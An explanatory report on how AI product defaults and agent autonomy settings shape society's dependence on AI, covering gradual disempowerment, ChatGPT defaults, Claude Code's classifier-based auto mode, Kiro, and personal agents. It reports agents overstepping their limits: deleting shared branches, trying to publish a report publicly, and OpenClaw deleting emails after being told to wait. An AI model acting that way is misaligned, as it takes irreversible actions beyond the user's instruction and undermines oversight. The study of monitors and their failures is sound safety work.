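# How AI developers' product and design choices shape society's dependence on AI

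## What dependence on AI is, and which design choices bear on it

People, firms and institutions depend on artificial intelligence (AI) when they can no longer do something adequately without it, or feel that they can't. The best-known AI systems come from a few developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies build the underlying models and also design the finished products. They decide whether a system asks before it acts, what kind of answer to reward in training, how easily a user can hand over a decision, and whether a business product helps an employee with a task or takes it over. These choices affect how people use AI and may affect how well they can manage without it.

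### Reliance, dependence, deference and displacement

Reliance means using AI output or actions in one's own work or life, and it is often sensible. The owner of a small letting agency who uses a chatbot to write to her tenants relies on it without being dependent, as long as she reads and corrects the drafts and could write the letters herself. If the service fails after a year and she finds that she cannot write a decent letter, she has become dependent. Deference means adopting the AI's view on a question that was one's own to decide. The owner defers if a tenant asks for two months' grace on the rent and she does what the chatbot recommends without weighing the case. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people did. It happens if the owner lets her part-time assistant go because the chatbot handles the post, even if the owner can still write good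 letters herself.

Researchers measure reliance by what people do with a machine's advice, separately from how they feel about it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), over-reliance is usually unintentional and grows when the user and the system are badly matched in trust or expectations. These measures all concern single decisions, but someone who accepted only correct advice for years could still lose the ability to do the work alone.

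*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sets out a four-level scale of dependence on AI. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the study examined conversations with Anthropic's own chatbot. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. At the second, the user checks it habitually and feels some discomfort when it is missing. At the third, the user is distressed and has difficulty functioning without it, and at the fourth, the user cannot get through the day without it. The researchers do not count every lost skill as a harm. In their view, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but no power over her life. Nor do they treat all deference as harmful, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors, often rightly. They focus on whether people end up with false beliefs,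 or with judgments and actions that do not fit their own values.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, cites a study that measured a decline in medical skill. Clinicians who look for tumours during colonoscopies had a 6% lower detection rate after several months of working with AI assistance, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Losing this skill, unlike losing star navigation, can harm patients when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The review is more tentative about job displacement, finding no significant effect on overall employment so far. Computer Weekly reports that early evidence in the review points to junior positions in fields such as writing and translation as the most exposed.

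### The gradual disempowerment argument

One letting agent who cannot write letters is not a problem for society. The best-known argument that many such cases could add up to one is in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in January 2025. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, it does not involve a system seizing control.

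The argument starts by explaining why institutions serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. It is also because institutions cannot run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Firms need workers and paying customers, and governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and the consent of the population. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, puts particular weight on consent, because people who can strike, rebel or stop turning up for work have to be kept reasonably content.

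AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. A state that relies on taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think than one that relies on taxes on their wages. Yet each step in this direction looks attractive to whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does better will lose business to one that does not, and officials, publishers and armies face similar pressure, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it. People's loss of influence also spreads from one area to another, since firms that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing law and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, which the paper describes as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. All of this could happen without any AI disobeying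 its instructions or plotting with other AIs.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the original paper, connect this scenario to ordinary chatbot use. They argue that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If the humans in those teams mostly pass along what the AI produces, and the teams still win because they are faster, more and more of the important work will express values that nobody in particular holds.

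The main objection is that people would notice. The researcher Tom Davidson makes it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*: because the process is slow, people will understand it far better once it is under way than they do now, and they can use powerful AI to help them respond. The more complete the loss, the stronger everyone's incentive to stop it. He also doubts that the people at the top would lose out at all. Wages may vanish, but humans will still own the capital, and the leaders of a few states and companies are few enough to strike a deal. In his view the convincing versions of the scenario either need AI that does not do what people want, or they end with power in the hands of a small human elite. (For the letting agent's assistant the second outcome might not feel very different.)

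Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related sociological complaint that the scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. They leave out conflict and organised opposition, although societies have often fought over new technologies and changed the course of those technologies. Jedlička still expects that fear and anticipation of advanced AI could cause upheavals of their own.

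Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that the means of resistance weaken too. For instance, citizens might use the state to protect jobs, but the companies that gain from replacing workers will be using their growing wealth to influence that same state. Replying to Davidson online, Kulveit also questioned whether formal ownership guarantees control. British officials still collect customs revenue in the king's name, but the king long ago lost any say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through open conflict, citing the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II.

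Culture is the hardest case for the objection. *Memetic Capture* (2026) accepts that people can in principle recognise economic or political losses, but argues that cultural change alters the preferences people would use to judge it, so they may never feel they have lost anything. Davidson replies that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who flourish.

Davidson's case is stronger for the late stages, when losses would be large and hard to deny, than for the early ones, when a single replacement saves somebody an hour and causes no harm that anyone can identify. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Neither side has data on whole societies. But to correct course, people must be able to see when AI has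 taken over a task and must still have another way to do it, and both depend partly on how companies design their products.

### Four kinds of choice

One kind of design choice concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code, sending email or buying things. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve, review or take over. Developers can keep it low with permission prompts, in which the agent asks the user to approve a single action before carrying it out, or raise it by removing the prompts. Anthropic has had to make this choice for Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and OpenAI and Meta have had to make it for personal agents that run errands.

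For consumer chatbots, the choice is what to optimise for. Developers train them with a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. In one common method, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the score. Sharma and colleagues point out that such ratings mostly capture what pleases people in the moment, which may not serve them in the long run. Companies also track engagement, including time spent, messages sent and the share of users who return the next day. Engagement matters most for companion products, chatbots that a company offers as a friend, partner or character and that users form a continuing relationship with.

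Design choices also affect how a person hands a decision to an AI system. A product can give options and reasons or just a verdict, and it can show or omit how uncertain the answer is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* lists several factors that encourage people to stop checking, including frictionless interfaces, missing estimates of uncertainty, and organisations that treat AI output as authoritative.

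Developers also choose whether the products they build and advertise to businesses aim at augmentation, where AI helps a person do a task, or automation, where AI completes the task with little human involvement. Usage data can show whether customers actually use AI for augmentation or automation. Employers still decide whom to hire and dismiss.

### Why defaults matter

Much of this depends on defaults, the settings a product uses unless the user changes them. To change a default, a person has to know the setting exists, understand what it does and make the effort.

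ChatGPT provides a rough measure of how few people switch from the default model. Reasoning models spend extra computation on planning and checking before they answer. They are slower and cost more to run, so providers tended to offer quicker models first and leave the others in a drop-down menu, as Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) explained. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router, a component that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who reposted the figures, remarked on how few people had ever used the old menu to upgrade. The Plus figure is stronger evidence because these were paying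 customers. The launch of a new model probably drew some extra use, so the router may not account for the whole rise.

Four months later OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Their questions then went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the company's cheapest model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on WIRED's reporting, put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. In May 2026 OpenAI changed the default again, to a model with more accurate and more personal answers. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that this could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. It also observed that even subtle changes to a chatbot can set off a backlash, which supports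 Davidson because it shows that users sometimes notice such changes.

OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to a post by its finance chief reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. At that size, each percentage point is about ten million people, and a single setting works much like a public rule because it applies to everyone at once and few people opt out. Sometimes they can't opt out. According to OpenAI's help pages, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna by default and cannot use its sibling, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a public rule, such a setting is not debated in a parliament, and the company can replace it overnight.

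Users can leave a product more easily than they can escape a law, but they may be less likely to leave once it is part of their routines. OpenAI's finance chief also said that after six months people send 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes the same trend. These are the company's figures about its own product. They show growing reliance but don't measure whether the same people could still do the work alone.

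### AI features that arrive switched on

Defaults also bring AI to people who did not seek it out. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how this happens in software that had worked without generative AI. The three researchers, from the University of Strasbourg and the Paris group Designers Éthiques, had French government grants. Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 programs and apps. These came from their own use, from friends and colleagues, and from open calls on social media. The researchers compared them with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns.

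Several features had what the catalogue calls "bad defaults", settings that do not serve the user's interests. Strava, an app for recording runs and rides, began adding AI comments to users' activities with no way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically. Viewers could turn the dubbing off for one video at a time, but the researchers found no setting to turn it off permanently. In Notion, a program for notes and databases, every new database came with an "AI Summary" field. Users could delete any other field but could only "ignore" this one. Pressing the space bar in Notion also opened the AI assistant, while every other command needed a slash, so people opened the assistant by accident. Other apps offered "maybe later" where a user might have wanted to say no.

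Beignon and colleagues see a commercial reason for these design choices. Companies have invested heavily in AI and need people to use it, partly to justify higher prices. They cite Microsoft, which announced in January 2025 that it would raise the price of its office software by 30% for family subscriptions and 43% for personal ones as it added AI features. They make no claim about individual designers' intentions and acknowledge that some may have wanted to make AI accessible to new users.

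The study has clear limits as evidence about dependence. It is mainly about AI's environmental impact. The sample reflects the apps that the authors and their contacts happen to use, so they give no counts. They also did not measure how users responded, which matters because an AI summary that nobody reads creates no reliance. The examples do show that well-known companies have made AI the default in everyday software and made it tiresome or impossible to avoid. The French search engine Qwant, for example, put a large box of AI answers above its ordinary results, so users had to scroll further to reach those results.

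### The question of responsibility

One of the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* held that if deployers fail to use existing methods for reducing overreliance, "it will be their responsibility". This was one opinion from a large panel. One counterargument is that users accept the defaults, employers cut the jobs, and a developer that holds back may just lose customers to one that does not. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the original paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit doubted that the leading AI companies have much leverage over the process, and added that it is not in their interest to look at it too closely. If a developer sets a default, millions of users leave it in place, and employers then reorganise their offices around it, how much of the resulting dependence and job loss the developer is responsible for depends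 largely on the test applied, such as whether it could foresee the harm or had a workable alternative.

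## Claude Code's change from asking permission to approving actions automatically

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed a default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Previously, the agent asked the user for permission before running most commands. Under the new default, a second AI model checks the commands instead, and the user seldom has to approve anything. Anthropic sells the product and ran or paid for most of the research on the change, but it published enough detail for outsiders to examine its reasoning.

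### From a cautious default to an automatic one

Claude Code usually works on the programmer's own computer. Given a task such as repairing a failing test, it reads files, edits them and runs commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the programmer could, including deleting a company's database. The original default was cautious because of that danger. It required the user to approve every edit and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained in March 2026, so users could not start a large task and walk away. Programmers who found this tiresome could turn off all the checks with a setting Anthropic had named "dangerously skip permissions".

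Auto mode was a compromise between the two. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that Anthropic's staff had been using it since January. The first customers could try it from 24 March. At that stage users had to turn it on, and Anthropic advised them to run it in isolated environments.

Less than five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, on the technology site 9to5Mac, that the change took effect on 14 August. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch. Large corporate customers had more time before the change so that their administrators could review it. By December, Anthropic's documentation page *Choose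 a permission mode* listed auto mode as the starting mode for anyone using a recent version in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. This took automatic approval well beyond programmers, since Anthropic had by then merged its ordinary chatbot with Cowork, an agent product. In *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, Anthropic promised users that they would hand over the task and "keep the final say". All of the published evidence, however, concerns Claude Code.

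The same model can run in any of these modes. This fits the argument in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has separately from how capable it is.

### How the automatic check works

Many actions skip the check, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the March 2026 version. The agent may read and search files freely, since that changes nothing. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers keep a history of those files and can undo the edits. Users can write rules that always allow or forbid certain actions, but auto mode ignores the broadest "allow" rules, which would let the riskiest commands through unchecked.

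Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that judges whether each action is acceptable before it runs. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, it reconsiders the action with longer reasoning. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the fast judgement alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the full procedure blocked 0.4%.

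The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway the result with a plausible excuse. More than twenty rules list what to block, including destroying data beyond recovery, sending internal data to outsiders, disabling logs and changing shared systems without review. The classifier also judges whether the user asked for the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from a real incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program), and the agent started deleting branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

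The agent continues working if the classifier allows an action. When the classifier blocks one, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode always blocks sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

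### Approval fatigue

Anthropic begins its case for the change by noting that users approve 97% of permission prompts (in March it gave the figure as 93%). Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, reported almost the same rate, 97.1%, from a week of sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Both companies suspect approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

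The approval rate alone cannot establish this. If 97% of proposed actions are harmless, a user who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97% of them, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. What users did to avoid the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to permit practically anything. About 62% had either used the mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

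Programmers changed Claude Code's default in large numbers, whereas hardly any ChatGPT users had picked a better model from the old menu. Programmers are used to changing settings, and Claude Code's permission requests interrupted them all day. For many of them, the alternative to auto mode was no check at all, so automatic approval means more supervision than before. Willison told Wu that he still mostly ran Claude Code without checks and felt "incredibly guilty about it", although he had started moving to auto mode about three weeks earlier.

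### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then measured how auto mode handled the same commands.

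The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
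| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human check on top of the classifier would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Stopping those six would have required people to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it let through. If they had refused 15% of both groups, they would have caught about 17 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of 6.

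Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed level. This is the most direct evidence of fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through fifty prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

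Fatigue also cannot explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start, when they had seen few prompts. One likely reason is that they had nothing to lose, since the code was not theirs and professional testers may assume that a test environment is safe to break. A programmer might catch well over 17% of dangerous commands if they would delete her own work. She would have to do vastly better to match the classifier, though, so the classifier would probably still come out ahead in a more realistic test, even if by a different margin.

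Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main result, writing that constant requests to click "OK" were clearly not going to produce safe behaviour. But he noted that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

### What an attentive person could add

The testers represented people who approve prompts without reading them carefully. Anthropic was more modest in March than in August about how auto mode compares with someone who does read the prompts carefully. It had collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for users who had been running with no checks, but called auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who approved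 every action carefully.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage in judging consent because they know what they meant, without inferring it from a few messages as the classifier must. The experiment with paid testers could hardly reveal this advantage, because the planted commands were plainly dangerous and the project belonged to nobody in the study.

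Some professionals limit which actions they let auto mode approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the health technology company Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

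### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

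These were real users with something at stake, which makes up for the main weakness of the experiment. But auto mode was still optional, and those who chose it may have been more experienced or working on safer tasks. If other programmers, like the Gusto engineer, return to manual approval for their riskiest work, that alone would produce part of the difference by putting more of the potential disasters in the manual group. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be quite different if the safety systems flagged one mode's sessions more readily than the other's. The result is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence that auto mode itself prevents harm.

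### Asking less often about larger matters

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Presumably, many of the same people respond to both.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI models to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and which commands to run). A typical session had about four instructions from the user, each of which set off about ten actions. This suggests that prompts about single actions interrupt users many times a session over decisions they have mostly handed to Claude, whereas users can review a plan once, in ordinary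 language, and it covers decisions they still regard as their own.

Asking people for approval less often, and about larger decisions, seems to be a better use of their attention, but the figures do not prove it. People who ask for a plan may be more careful users or may be doing harder work, and people often reject a plan simply because they want a different design, even when nothing in it is dangerous. The vendor planted dangerous steps in permission prompts to see how many people would notice, but no one has done the same with plans.

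Users also cannot tell from a plan what an agent will improvise later. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report internally would have had no warning of this, so approving plans works best when the steps are also checked automatically. Claude Code offers both, but the documentation lists planning as a separate mode from the new default.

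### How new and experienced users supervise

Before the default changed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of the agent changes as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on around 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction.

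Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave a more skeptical reading of the same figures, under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns. Their higher rate may mean closer attention, but Anthropic notes that it may also mean they take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

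Claude Code also provides some oversight by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. People seem to watch less as the work gets harder. For agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude estimated these percentages from the records, and Anthropic treats them as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

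All of this describes people who began under the old default, which Anthropic acknowledged pushed newcomers towards approving actions one at a time. That may have been a sort of apprenticeship. Wu recalled that in the early days she read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused, and only later began to delegate more. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that he could no longer remember pressing "yes". Someone who starts on auto mode today skips the stage Wu went through, and the February data don't show whether such a user will learn when to interrupt. The tester experiment gives some reason to doubt that most people learned much from the prompts.

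Drawing on its February study, Anthropic advised governments against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that such rules would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It proposed asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this advice. In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck, and business users complete about 25% more code changes. The later experiment nonetheless supports the objection to compulsory prompts. But it did not test how well people can monitor an agent and intervene, because the testers only had to accept or refuse a command and never had to notice a problem in a long run of unattended work.

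### Amazon's version in Kiro

Amazon released a similar feature in Kiro, called "Approve for me", on 10 November 2026. Kiro had been asking permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users had complained publicly about the prompts. One wrote that he was tired of approving every request. As with Claude Code, some users had turned the prompts off altogether, and 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that let every tool run without approval.

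Kiro's new feature applies the user's own rules first and sends whatever they do not cover to an AI reviewer. The reviewer lets safe actions run, blocks unsafe ones and passes unclear ones to the user. If three steps in a row include a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking for permission and explains why. In a week of use by Amazon's own staff, rules settled around 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. The reviewer passed about 2% of its cases to a person, or roughly 6 in every 1,000 actions. Amazon did not publish a test of how many dangerous actions the reviewer catches, so its evidence for the feature is the approval rate and the complaints.

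Amazon left the feature off by default in Kiro and offered it only to paying users, who are also charged for the reviews. Anthropic turned auto mode on by default for new Claude Code users and stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier. New Claude Code users therefore have to turn auto mode off if they want to approve actions themselves. Kiro also depends on Anthropic, because its reviewer currently runs on an Anthropic model.

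### Whether users could take over the work

Dependence has less to do with whether people catch a bad command than with whether they still understand the work and could continue without the agent. The tester experiment did not measure that understanding or ability. A programmer can approve a dangerous command and still know the program thoroughly, so evidence that prompts protect poorly does not show what happens to people's skills once the prompts are gone. Nor is it a reason to think that keeping the prompts would preserve those skills, since a conscientious beginner can read every prompt without being able to write any of the code.

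In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task at hand, whether that was programming, accounting or law. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Users' knowledge therefore still makes a difference, especially when something goes wrong. However, the study compared different users and did not track whether individuals knew less after a year of delegating.

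Training as a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Most of the people in other jobs probably never had programming skills to lose, but they may end up with programs they cannot repair without AI. For example, a lawyer might have Claude Code build a tool that flags missing clauses in contracts. If the tool breaks while Claude Code is unavailable, she can go back to reading the contracts herself, provided she has kept in practice.

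Companies can become dependent even when their employees keep their skills. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, and Magnussen said the standard process its engineers now follow is "really only possible because of auto mode". Its engineers might still be able to write the code by hand, but the company has organised their work on the assumption that they won't have to.

At many companies, people still review the finished code after an agent has worked unattended. Anthropic has begun to automate that review as well. Wu said that her team was trying to reach a point where "humans don't need to be in the loop". Engineers responsible for the core of Claude Code still review every change to it by hand, but an AI reviewer alone now handles many changes to the outer parts. Over more than six months, the team gradually ended human review of particular files once the AI reviewer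 was catching all the problems in them, and it added the cause of each later failure to the reviewer's tests. Wu described thorough checks on the AI reviewer's accuracy but mentioned none on how well the engineers still know the code they have stopped reading.

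## Personal agents that act without being asked: Dots and Muse

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents released in September 2026, can start on errands and paperwork that their users have not mentioned, whereas a Claude Code session begins when a programmer types an instruction. Dots and Muse run on their developers' computers at all hours, read the accounts that users connect, and return with suggestions or partly finished tasks.

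Meta announced Muse on 8 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026) and offers most of it free. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September, at first only on its more expensive plans. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a small release would help the company and its users learn how people use Dots. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

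### What each agent may do on its own

Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). Between conversations, the dot looks through its connected apps for ways to help. On its launch page, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), OpenAI calls this "proactive research" and says it is limited to read-only tools, so the dot can read an email at this stage but cannot send or delete one.

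If the dot finds something, it can prepare the next step. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, drew up the invoice and sent it after he approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some American users' dots have also been able to text them unprompted since late October, but cannot text anyone else.

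Muse works similarly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that makes unprompted suggestions from details a person mentioned only once, and can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list. Once a user gives it a goal, Muse keeps working after they close the app. It can fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf.

Both companies promise that their agents will ask before taking sensitive actions. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples. A separate agent called Sentinel checks everything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed, much as auto mode's classifier checks Claude Code's commands. Dots also go through a separate check before they act, and users can write "Custom Rules" for them, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

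Dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the sign-in once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026).

People can skip connecting any apps when they set up a dot, according to ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026), and a dot without a connected inbox has no email to search. OpenAI was similarly cautious with Pulse, a 2025 forerunner that gave users daily researched updates. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) reported that Pulse's app connections were off by default. However, OpenAI has enabled Dots by default for companies on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan.

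Muse users choose which apps to connect, and whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. They can also adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Meta's launch announcement does not give the default for either setting. The defaults matter because most Muse users will keep them if they are like the ChatGPT users who ignored the old model menu.

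### Who decides that something needs deciding

Someone who asks a chatbot for help has already noticed a problem and judged it worth some attention. An agent that acts without being asked does both before the user does. She may still make every decision the agent brings to her, but the agent chooses which ones to bring.

Permission prompts let the user refuse a bad action, but no prompt appears when the agent overlooks a letter or treats it as unimportant. Busy people overlook letters too, and an agent may well overlook fewer. But the user cannot find out how many it misses without reading the whole inbox herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

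Suppose that the owner of the letting agency connects such an agent to her email, and a tenant writes to ask for two months' grace on the rent. The agent could handle the request under any of three settings:

- **Suggest.** The agent tells her that the tenant has asked for more time and that she may want to answer today. She reads the email, thinks about what she knows of him and writes the reply. She has handed over only the noticing.
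- **Act after confirmation.** The agent shows her a finished reply offering one month, with a button to send it. She can change or reject it, but her starting point is now one month, and she may not think of phoning him instead.
- **Act and report.** The agent sends the reply, and she reads in an evening summary that she has granted one month. To reverse this she would have to break a promise made in her name.

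The settings differ most on days when she is too busy to look. Under the first two, the tenant waits and she has committed to nothing, while the third treats her silence as consent. Dots and Muse, as their makers describe them, mostly combine the first two, although OpenAI also lets users define what a dot may do on its own. Many Claude Code users wrote such rules once they tired of permission prompts. A personal agent that asks about a few errands a day will cause less fatigue than those prompts did, but it will ask more often if people give it more to do.

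The power to choose what a user thinks about also has commercial value, since an agent that looks for things to suggest could suggest many purchases. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, says it puts no ads in Muse and keeps users' conversations out of its ad systems, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

### An agent that did not wait

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and, as she wrote on X, "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

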